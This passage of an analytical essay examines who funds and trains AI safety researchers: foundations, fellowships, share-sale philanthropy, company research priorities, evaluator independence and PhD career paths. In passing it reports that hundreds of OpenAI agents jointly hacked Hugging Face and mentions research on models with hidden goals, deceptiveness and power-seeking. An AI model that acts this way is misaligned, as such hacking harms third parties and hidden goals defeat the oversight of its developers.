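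Foundations also make grants quickly. Within 12 days of the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the foundation's largest AI safety grant took six weeks. By comparison, NSF gave applicants to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems about three months just to write their proposals. Tsimerman's institute is also meant to bring experienced people into the field, which would ease the shortage of supervisors more than another intake of beginners would.

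Most of these large grants go to independent organisations. But Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, concentrates on academic research and is the closest private equivalent to NSF. Its first round gave $10 million to 27 projects, or about $370,000 each, and it called the field "underfunded" in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Its 2026 call, Science of Trustworthy AI, offers one- to three-year grants in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to $5 million or more. Schmidt Sciences also offers researchers time on its own computers and credits for commercial models, which students on ordinary grants often lack.

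If Schmidt Sciences spends $20 million this year and half of it goes to students at $100,000 per student per year, it would fund 100 student-years, or about 17 doctorates. On the same assumptions, NSF's dedicated programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, funded fewer than ten. One family foundation may therefore be training more people in university AI safety research than the NSF programme did.

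The comparison makes the foundation's funding look slightly better than it is. The foundation caps overhead at 10 per cent, so more of each grant reaches the researchers, but the university still has to heat the building and run the payroll. If these costs exceed 10 per cent, the university pays the difference out of its other income, and a laboratory funded entirely by such grants would run at a loss.

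### What a fellowship teaches and what a doctorate teaches

The best-known private training programme is MATS, a fellowship that turned away about 19 in 20 applicants this summer. Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS. MATS began with a cohort of five fellows and had trained 446 people by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. The 12-week summer programme gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals, travel and a research manager.

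The stipend and computing come to $27,000. If everything else doubled that, a doctorate at $570,000 would still cost as much as ten fellowships.

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. That would be around 360 people, almost a third as many as the roughly 1,100 the 2025 headcount found in technical and policy work together. About a tenth of alumni have co-founded organisations. One of these, Timaeus, got its first funding in 2023 from individuals who make small grants through the platform Manifund. It has since merged with Resolution, which now has the $160 million grant (Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*). Private money therefore paid for the founders' training, their first months and the later expansion, with no government involvement.

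It is harder to say how much of this MATS caused. It admits one in 20 applicants, and those it admits already want to work on AI safety, so many would probably have done so anyway. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about what they thought the programme had done for them, they mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, and a stronger CV, professional connections or a mentor's reference 75 times in all. Only 123 people answered, and satisfied alumni are more likely to respond.

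A reference can help one applicant get a job that another would have taken, which adds nobody to the field. But employers struggle to tell which candidates are good, so a trusted mentor's recommendation may also fill a job that would otherwise have stayed open. The 63 people whom mentors ranked this summer but who got no offer would be a useful comparison group if someone tracked them.

A MATS fellowship lasts twelve weeks, which is enough for one small project. A fellow typically spends the early weeks settling on a question with a mentor, then writes a research plan, runs the experiments and presents a poster at a symposium. Fellows learn how to pick a question that fits the time available and how to use the field's tools. Unlike a doctorate, the fellowship can't teach them what to do when a year's work turns out to rest on a mistake, and it gives them little practice in choosing the next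 three questions because it ends before they have properly answered the first.

A doctoral student in a department where nobody works on AI safety may become a very good researcher without learning the field's open problems or meeting anyone who hires in it. Three months at MATS would fill those gaps at low cost. The fellowship is probably the better use of money for someone who already knows how to do research, but for a new graduate it looks more like an extended test of whether to go on.

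The critics' case depends on universities more than it first appears to, because fellowships work best for people who have already had, or will later get, several years of training elsewhere. In computing, universities and the federal government pay for most of that training. If public support for computing doctorates fell sharply, MATS might get as many applicants as before, but fewer who were prepared to benefit from the program.

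### Money from share sales

Private funding may soon grow much larger. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares (Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). This autumn it went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

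Staff have also made pledges, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they donate. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises estimates by the technology site TechCrunch, puts the staff's pledges at about $23 billion and the company's matching at about $53 billion. Staff and institutions told TechCrunch they expected the money to go largely to AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. If 1 per cent of that $76 billion went to technical safety research, the $760 million would fund Kraprayoon's programme for 19 years.

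Little of this money has arrived yet. Many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Even then, a donor can put shares into a donor-advised fund, take the tax deduction at once and decide years later which charity gets the money (Fortune, 2026). The founders' pledge is also "voluntary, revocable", in the words of Canelakes's (2026) headline. And some of the money will go to other causes. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5 per cent of the company, made its first commitment, $200 million, to research on how AI affects workers.

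In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht worries that such money has too few places to go. Leicht is writing about political advocacy in Washington, where only a handful of safety groups are ready to take large donations and most of them use the same tactics. New donors must either give large sums to those few groups, which invites a backlash, or hold off altogether.

Training has a milder version of the same problem. An organisation can absorb $70 million only if it already has managers, a reputation and somebody the funder trusts, so large sums tend to go to groups the funders know. Manifund expects AI company staff to give a great deal of money and sees too few good projects to spend it on, though it is raising funds for a programme meant to find more projects. An open government competition reaches different people. NSF's competition reached groups at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech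 that a funder working from the 2025 list of AI safety organisations would have missed.

### How long private money lasts

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in roughly six months. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and the fund collapsed with it. A student who had started a doctorate that autumn relying on money promised by the fund would have lost it in the first term.

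The main risk is Anthropic's share price rather than a repeat of the fraud, because Anthropic is a working company with large revenues. At the offer price of $83, the Public Benefit Fund's roughly 850 million shares were worth about $70 billion. The fund's value would halve if the share price did, but if the price rises by more than half, the fund may receive another 2 per cent of the company, which would take it to nearly $150 billion. This makes the fund's value too unpredictable to plan a series of five-year doctoral intakes around.

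A crash in AI shares would shrink most of these funders together, even though funding is becoming less concentrated. Coefficient Giving's share of the total in the table falls from 72 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in 2026, but the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and many of the new donors will be Anthropic's own staff. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* makes this point about the two largest funders in effective altruism, which now depend on the same volatile source. A crash would probably also reduce the companies' hiring in the same months, so graduates would lose their grants and their most likely employers at once.

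The risk that a funder will stop paying affects long training much more than short training. If a funder has a one-in-ten chance of stopping each year, a fellow on a 12-week programme has about a 98 per cent chance of being paid to the end, while a student who needs 5.7 years has about a 55 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 5.7).

Governments also stop funding research. DARPA's budget for university computer science fell by 43 per cent over several years in the early 2000s, NSF has archived its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, and the grant terminations of 2025 and 2026 hit researchers who thought their grants were safe. On this record, public money is hardly steadier than private money. Having both helps a laboratory because they tend to be cut for different reasons, public money in a budget fight and private money when a share price falls. In the study of late NIH grants, laboratories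 with only one grant lost people, while those with several came through unharmed.

A private funder could also remove most of the risk by paying the full cost of a doctorate at the start. An organisation committing $1 billion a year could easily do this.

### Would public money replace private money?

Public money can crowd out private money directly, when a private funder sees the government paying and spends elsewhere, or indirectly, by raising researchers' salaries, as Goolsbee argued. It can also crowd in private money by making private spending more worthwhile. A government grant may lead to a finding that a company wants to develop, or pay to train the people the company needs to start a laboratory.

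The effect of government research funding on private research spending is hard to measure because governments like to support industries that are already growing, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, got round this by using defence research, whose budget depends heavily on wars and politics. They compared industries across rich countries, and also individual French firms. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, private research spending there rose by 5 to 6 per cent. Employment of researchers also rose, so the extra money did not just raise their pay, which was Goolsbee's concern.

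If the government and companies each spend $1 billion in an industry, an extra $100 million of public money would bring in $50 million to $60 million of private money. This is good evidence against the Cato Institute's general claim that public research spending drives out private spending.

The percentages can't be carried over to AI safety, though. If Kraprayoon's $40 million programme were all the public spending, a 10 per cent increase would be $4 million. That could not plausibly cause an $89 million increase in private funding, which is 5 per cent of the $1.78 billion expected. Defence contracts also go largely to firms, which can later use the same engineers and laboratories on civilian products. A grant for a doctoral student gives a company much less to build on, at least until the student graduates.

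Evidence from universities is less encouraging for supporters of public funding. Babina and colleagues found that when federal funding for a field collapsed, other sources made up about a third of what researchers lost. If those sources would also pull back by a third of any new public grant, that third replaces money that would have come anyway, and the real cost of an additional doctorate rises from $570,000 to about $855,000. AI has far richer private funders than most of the fields in that study, and if they would have paid for half, the cost is $1.14 million.

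The effect of a public grant also depends on what the funder it replaces does with the money saved. A company that no longer needs to sponsor a student may keep the money, but a foundation that exists partly to reduce the risks of AI will probably spend it elsewhere in the same field. AI safety research could therefore end up better funded overall even if public grants only replaced foundation funding for the same number of students. Private money has also gone through public programmes, with Open Philanthropy contributing to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and OpenAI to the British government's Alignment Project.

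Those two cases suggest why a public programme might help even where money is plentiful. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time, and it turns down good proposals to concentrate on large grants. A grant officer has little reason to spend an afternoon on a professor's request for $300,000 to fund one student when the same afternoon could go towards directing $70 million. NSF has the reviewers and the contracts with universities to handle hundreds of such requests. The field may therefore need the administrative capacity of a public programme more than it needs public money.

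Private money can also crowd out academic training by drawing professors away from universities. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to raise salaries, and Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally do. If Resolution hires a professor with four doctoral students, the field gets more research this year but perhaps four fewer trained researchers in later years.

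### How far this answers the third premise

Critics of the third premise, that private funders will not pay for enough of this training or for the right kind, are largely right about short training. Companies and foundations already run fellowships, fund them well and hire from them, and a few million dollars more would cover this summer's waiting list at MATS. A government that set up another three-month fellowship would be paying for something private donors already fund.

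Private funders treat doctorates differently, although they could afford to pay for them. Starting 100 new doctoral students every year and supporting each to the end would cost about $57 million a year, less than 6 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. It is unclear how much private money reaches doctoral students now, but the largest grants are going to organisations that hire people who can already do research. Coefficient Giving says openly that it thinks AI could transform the world within the next few years, and it has a team that plans specifically for that. If so, a student who starts in 2027 and finishes in 2032 may well be too late.

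The claim that government funding is needed therefore holds for doctorates, mainly because the funders who could most easily pay for them doubt there is time to train researchers that way. If they are right, a government has no better reason than they do to start paying. But if there turn out to be ten years more than they expect, the field will reach the late 2030s with plenty of money and too few people able to lead a research group.

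## What private funding leaves out

Private funders could easily pay for doctorates in AI safety but mostly fund other things. Economists have long expected private funding to fall short for basic research and general training, for a different reason in each case. Both theories are about companies and only partly fit AI companies.

### Research that competitors can use

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies spend less on basic research than it is worth to society. Nobody knows in advance what the research will be good for, so a company that pays for it may make a discovery that is useful mainly to somebody else. Kenneth Arrow reached a similar conclusion in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He added that knowledge is hard to sell because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they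 have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay.

Shared benefits prevent companies from funding research only when no single company gains enough to cover the cost. Suppose a way of telling when an AI model has detected that it is being tested costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain $20 million, but a company that paid for the work alone and published it would lose $6 million. They could split the cost, though each would rather the other four paid. The AI Safety Fund is a cost-sharing arrangement of this kind, and it has raised only about $10 million. If the method were worth $12 million to one company, that company would pay for it and its competitors would benefit for free.

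Frontier AI companies evidently gain enough from a good deal of safety research to fund it themselves. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 31 months. Such research helps a company's reputation with customers and recruits, prepares it for regulation and sometimes improves the product. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers began as a safety technique but also made the chatbots more helpful. Nelson expected companies with many products to support more basic research because they are more likely to have a use for whatever it discovers. His reasoning applies especially well to a company that sells one model for almost every purpose.

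A better reason to expect too little safety research is that accidents can hurt people who have no dealings with the company. If an AI agent might do $1 billion of damage to strangers, but courts would make its developer pay only $100 million, the developer has too little reason to prevent the accident, even if it can keep all its discoveries to itself. Stricter liability would address this more directly than a research grant. A grant might produce a way to prevent the accident, but the developer would still have little reason to use it if it was expensive.

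### Who pays for general training

Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) is the standard source for the argument that companies avoid paying for general training because they can't recover the cost. The trainee may leave, and if the trainee stays, the company has to match what a competitor would pay.

Becker expected trainees to pay for general training themselves, through fees or low wages while they learn. That describes computing fairly well. About three-quarters of American master's students in the subject pay their own way, and a doctoral student who lives on a $40,000 stipend instead of taking a $200,000 job is in effect paying $160,000 a year. On this theory, students need a subsidy only if they can't afford to wait for the higher salary, or if society gains something from their later work that the salary doesn't reflect. Students from poor families meet the first condition and those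 who will go on to modestly paid research at a university or nonprofit meet the second, but a well-off student heading for a frontier AI company meets neither.

Companies do sometimes pay for general training. In *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), a study of German apprenticeships, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke proposed that they do so because an employer learns how good its trainees are while other employers can't tell. Suppose training raises the value of a researcher's work by $100,000 a year, but other employers, unsure of the researcher's ability, raise their offers by only $60,000. The company that did the training can match those offers and keep the other $40,000 a year. If the training cost $60,000, the company recovers that in 18 months.

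This fits a field whose employers give the most weight to having worked with a candidate. It also suggests that companies should be least willing to train people for open research, because a fellow who publishes an impressive paper shows every competitor what they can do. Interpretability and other transparency research loses much of its value if nobody outside the company can read it, so on this theory, training people to do it is a good use of public money.

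OpenAI's fellowship fits the theory badly, because its fellows produce papers and datasets that competitors can presumably judge too. The fellowship may be short enough for recruitment and good publicity to cover its cost. Neither theory explains much about foundations, which don't need to recover their money and can fund research that companies neglect if they can identify it.

### What AI companies study

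Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did their study partly to help other funders avoid duplicating the companies' work. They searched the three companies' websites and an online archive of research papers for work published between January 2022 and July 2024, then put each paper in the best-fitting category.

| Area | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 |
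| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce any tendency to acquire power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report accurately what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs | 2 |
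| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build simple models with a known flaw, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Interpretability comes second, so the companies were not neglecting the subject recommended for public funding in one of the Federation of American Scientists' memos. There may still be a case for funding it at universities. Delaney and colleagues think academics are well placed to study it because it doesn't require the largest models and suits people who need to publish.

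A count of papers misses research that companies don't publish, and the search also missed some published work. For example, it left out Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, partly because the title contained none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered what a company would gain from each kind of research. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain unattractive to companies.

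Safety by design is a long-term bet that would do little for current products. Multi-agent safety is neglected because liability is unclear, as Kraprayoon also points out. Model organisms could get a company into legal trouble, because a developer that has shown how its products might be unsafe is more likely to lose a negligence case after an accident. Nelson and Arrow explain why a company might not pay to find something out, but this legal risk is a stronger reason for neglect because the company may be better off not knowing.

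The prediction about model organisms has not held up well. Delaney and colleagues did say that Anthropic, which pioneered the method, might continue using it, and it has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to identify it. This suggests that the values of a company's staff can outweigh its narrow interests, at least for a while.

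Multi-agent safety became urgent for OpenAI in July 2026, when hundreds of its agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Because all the agents were its own, OpenAI now has a strong reason to study how its agents behave in groups, but it has less reason to study how they behave with a competitor's agents.

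Other funders have meanwhile moved into two of the neglected areas. The British government put £59 million into a programme on safety by design. The private funder Coefficient Giving now gives generously to Redwood Research, which produced the only paper explicitly about control that Delaney and colleagues knew of. Critics of public grants can fairly cite Redwood as evidence that a foundation can spot a neglected subject and pay for it.

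### Risks that appear after release

Safety research can also neglect what happens once people start using a product. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five AI companies and six leading American universities. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and selected 1,178 on safety and reliability, a broader category than the one Delaney and colleagues used.

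About 18 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI were about safety and reliability, compared with 13 per cent of the universities' papers. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' focus on safety, because they have commercial reasons to keep other research secret, which makes safety a larger share of what they publish.

The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only university researchers still studied ethics and bias. Just 4 per cent of company papers dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that included persuasion, misinformation, and the use of AI in medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company might not want to publish evidence that its chatbot misleads patients, for example.

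But the figure for universities was only 6 per cent. The researchers identified these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so slightly different keywords could eliminate the difference. If universities neglect the same subjects almost as much, commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, and giving universities more money may not change much.

Limited access to data is probably part of the problem. AI companies have records of how people use their products and what goes wrong, and outsiders mostly don't. A doctoral student who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice needs real conversations, which a stipend doesn't provide. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers structured access to such data, probably with some legal protection for companies that provide it. Without that access, a government could train people for this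 research who then lack the data to do it.

### Research with human participants

Researchers can also study how AI affects people through experiments, observation or interviews, without access to company records. Such research is rare in AI safety, although it can overturn the assumptions behind technical work. For example, researchers who built tools to explain AI decisions assumed that explanations would help people use AI well, but later experiments showed that explanations can lead people to rely on AI too much and make worse decisions.

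For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about what stops them from running studies with human participants, and interviewed 17. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 on average, lack of funding at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8. One interviewee had to abandon a fully developed proposal for a study costing about $300,000 after losing a major grant. Another said a computational paper costs under $1,000.

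These are two people's estimates for very different kinds of work, and the second presumably leaves out salaries. Still, a professor with $300,000 and a need to publish can run many computational studies for the price of one like this. Money would also relieve some of the shortage of time, since a grant can pay staff to recruit participants and handle ethics approval.

Government funding would do less about supervisors' attitudes. Several interviewees had advisers who discouraged research with people or saw little value in it. One interviewee planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that seemed important while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. Technical researchers in the survey also valued research with people less than social scientists did, and collaborated less with other disciplines. A new grant that followed the usual route through computer science departments would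 therefore train more people in the methods those departments already favour. A fellowship that let students choose a supervisor in psychology, or a centre like York's that recruits from several disciplines, would be more likely to change this.

The interviewees probably overstate the demand for such studies, because people interested in the subject were more likely to agree to talk. Bo and colleagues also found private funding in this area. A manager at one nonprofit, which had no ethics board of its own, was paying for student fellowships at universities that had one.

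### Researchers who do not work for the companies

Supporters of public funding also argue that, even if companies studied every important subject, someone would have to be able to publish bad news about an AI product without risking their salary. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should stop trying to compete with company laboratories and act as a counterweight to them, by pursuing inconvenient questions and checking claims that others take on trust.

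The best-known recent example of what can happen to researchers inside a company comes from OpenAI, which confirmed in October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He answered that talking to METR was his job.

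OpenAI suspected the three of leaking secrets about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was helping METR, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Security staff found that some of them had messaged Greenblatt on Signal with disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press, and the three deny ever sharing confidential information with outsiders.

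Wang, by contrast, was told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access and had reported the latest mistake immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. It also refers to a significant breach of trust that the researchers' public letter leaves out, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, but it hasn't said publicly what the breach was.

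Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, but the argument for independence doesn't depend on the answer. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing confidentiality rules that any company might have, and those rules limit what its staff can tell the public. If the researchers are right, it punished people for doing safety work. In both cases, the company decides what its safety researchers may say to outsiders and can fire those who say something it doesn't allow. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

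Some employees of AI companies do speak out, however. In posts collected in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang estimated that the 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to set a pace for AI development were 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier AI companies. Before the firings, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. The three fired researchers also knew about plans for less transparent models because they worked at OpenAI. A professor on a public grant could have criticised those plans freely but would probably not have known about them.

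### The demand for outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to know a company from the inside while staying independent of it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, with limited redactions of, for example, customer data and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

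METR is the only organisation with employee-level access to Anthropic so far. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). OpenAI has run its own trial with people from METR and Redwood, and METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

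Six companies, including Google and Meta, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation. If each took in six evaluators, they would need 36, about as many people as METR employs. Demand for evaluators may therefore grow faster than private organisations can supply them, especially as METR already has more money than it can spend on hiring.

There is also some doubt about how independent current evaluators are. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and SE Gyges thinks METR would probably fail a similar test. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at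 any time.

The second complaint is about power, and only a law or a binding contract would resolve it. Training could help with the first complaint. AI safety grew out of a small community in which many people have worked, studied or lived together, and its private fellowships select partly on recommendations from existing members. Doctoral programmes at universities such as Virginia or York recruit from outside that circle. Their graduates would need experience with frontier models before they could evaluate one, but fewer of them would have friends at the company they were evaluating. This is one of the better arguments for public training grants, since private funders mostly give to groups they already know.

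### Whether the funder affects the findings

Independence matters mainly if funding changes what researchers study or conclude. The evidence that company money affects topics is fairly good, though indirect. Strauss and colleagues found that companies and universities publish on somewhat different subjects, but this may be because people who care about bias prefer to work at universities. Chesterman and Loy use the same comparison to argue that companies are skewing safety research, so they don't provide separate confirmation.

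Babina and colleagues found a shift from papers to patents after cuts in public funding. This is stronger evidence because they followed the same people over time, though they did not look at AI safety separately.

It is harder to say whether company money changes what AI researchers conclude. Several of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed doubted that company research is neutral, and one pointed out that companies gain by making their models look robust, but these are informed opinions rather than measurements.

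Medicine has better evidence on whether sponsorship biases research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and medical device studies and found that those sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the rest. Manufacturers may sponsor trials of the products most likely to work, which would explain some of the difference. But AI safety has fewer safeguards than medicine, where regulators often require companies to register their trials in advance, so there is little reason to expect AI companies' studies of their own products to be less biased.

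### The interests of foundations and governments

Critics of public grants can accept all this and still reply that foundations can pay for independent research, as they already do. Strauss and colleagues, who are as critical of AI companies as anyone in this debate, had support from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation, whose fortunes came from cars, online auctions and magazines.

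However, much of the new money for AI safety comes from the AI industry. Research that lowered Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent would also cut the value of its founders' $112 billion pledge by about $11 billion. A foundation that depends on such shares has less reason to welcome that research than one funded by an old car fortune.

That is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that anyone has acted on it. A researcher with a foundation grant is better protected than an AI company's employee, because the company can't fire them. Many of the donors became rich from AI while worrying about its dangers, and some may care more about the research than about the value of their shares. The larger risk is probably self-censorship. Someone who hopes for a grant from a fund with large holdings in Anthropic may choose to study a different company without the fund ever knowing.

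Government money has its own conditions. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), Philip Fox, a policy researcher in Berlin, proposed that governments jointly fund research on keeping AI systems under control. He wanted to present it as national security because everyone can agree on preventing cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. That is sensible politics, but it would do little for research that companies also neglect, such as work on bias or on chatbots that harm lonely teenagers. Fox also observes that governments are coming to depend on AI companies for defence and critical infrastructure. A defence ministry that relies on a company's model may be just as reluctant as the company to have the model's faults published.

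Some governments have withdrawn from research on subjects they dislike. Chesterman and Loy write that the United States has used research funding to force universities to comply ideologically. In April 2025 NSF began to cancel grants that no longer matched its priorities, naming misinformation among the subjects affected. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, it announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, bias was the one subject that only university researchers still pursued. Companies and universities both neglect misinformation. Foundations may now be a more dependable source of money for research on these two subjects than either government.

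A government has the most influence over research when officials choose the projects and can cancel them. It has less if outside experts choose, and if the university receives the full cost of each doctorate at the start, so that a new administration can't cut off a student's funding halfway through. These arrangements would protect students whose research is unwelcome to a company or a minister. But politicians would also gain less from the programme, and a legislature that wants research on national security may not vote for grants it can't steer.

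## Where publicly trained researchers go to work

A government can influence what students study by choosing which projects to fund, but it has much less influence over the jobs they take afterwards. In North America, most new AI PhDs join companies, so a legislature that pays to train independent critics of the AI industry, or experts for its own agencies, may end up training the industry's staff.

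### First jobs

The longest record comes from the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and asks them each year, in its Taulbee Survey, what jobs their new PhDs took. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the answers to track those who specialised in AI.

| Year | Companies | Universities | Government | Share joining companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
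| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

In 2010 these graduates split almost evenly between companies and universities. Companies accounted for nearly all the growth in the number hired until 2022, and universities have accounted for most of it since. Stanford HAI concludes that the figures challenge the popular story of a brain drain from universities. That story draws on figures like those in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), which reports that 70 per cent of AI-relevant PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023.

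Stanford HAI's conclusion may already be out of date. The AI figures end in 2024, and the Computing Research Association has since published 2025 results for all computing PhDs. Among 63 departments that reported every year, the share of graduates joining companies fell from 63.1 per cent in 2022 to 54.8 per cent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 per cent in 2025. If AI specialists followed the same pattern, their return to universities lasted about two years.

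Many of the university jobs are also temporary. The Taulbee Survey counts postdocs as academic jobs, whereas NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients* lists them separately. Of the 2,256 people who received a computing doctorate in 2024 and reported their plans, about 20 per cent were going to a postdoc, 57 per cent had a definite job and 22 per cent were still looking. Only about one in ten was going straight into a tenure-track post. So some of the apparent return to universities may be people waiting for companies to start hiring again.

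Small changes from year to year mean little, because departments lose track of many graduates. In 2025 they didn't know what 578 of the 2,093 new computing PhDs from American universities had gone on to do. Companies took 61.7 per cent of those whose jobs were known. The share of all graduates who joined companies could be anywhere from 45 per cent, if none of the missing graduates did, to 72 per cent, if all of them did. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports that on average only 73 per cent of American institutions answer the survey.

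No plausible error would change the government figure much, though. Nine new AI PhDs from the surveyed departments took government jobs in 2024, about a quarter as many people as METR employs.

### Professors who leave

Universities lose professors as well as students to companies. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Roman Jurowetzki, Daniel Hain and colleagues traced these moves through the employers that researchers listed on their papers. Researchers were most likely to move if they worked on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, or if their papers were heavily cited. Students who want to learn how neural networks behave would want the same researchers as supervisors.

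Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin measured the effect on students in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024). They identified more than 200 AI professors at North American universities who took company jobs between 2004 and 2018, and looked at the AI start-ups that students from those universities later founded. Students from universities that lost professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the professor who left had tenure, worked on deep learning or taught at a top university. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that the students learned less about AI.

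A university that loses professors may be in decline for other reasons, though Gofman and Jin checked whether events at particular universities or in particular cities could explain the result and thought it unlikely. Founding a company is also different from becoming a safety researcher, but if losing a professor harms students who plan to start companies, it probably harms those who plan to do research at least as much, since they depend more on their supervisors.

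Universities can spare new graduates much more easily. According to the Computing Research Association, the median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, or 13 to 14 over a 30-year career. Only one of those graduates has to become a professor to keep the number of professors steady. About one in ten goes straight into a tenure-track post, and some of those who become postdocs will get one later. Computing as a whole can therefore send most of its PhDs to companies without running out of teachers.

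AI safety has less room than other fields to lose researchers to companies, because it is trying to grow and already has too few trusted supervisors. Even so, training suffers less when a 28-year-old graduate joins a company than when a 45-year-old professor leaves while supervising four doctoral students. A government worried about a shortage of future teachers might do better to spend money on keeping professors than on restricting where graduates work.

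### A subsidy or the purpose of training?

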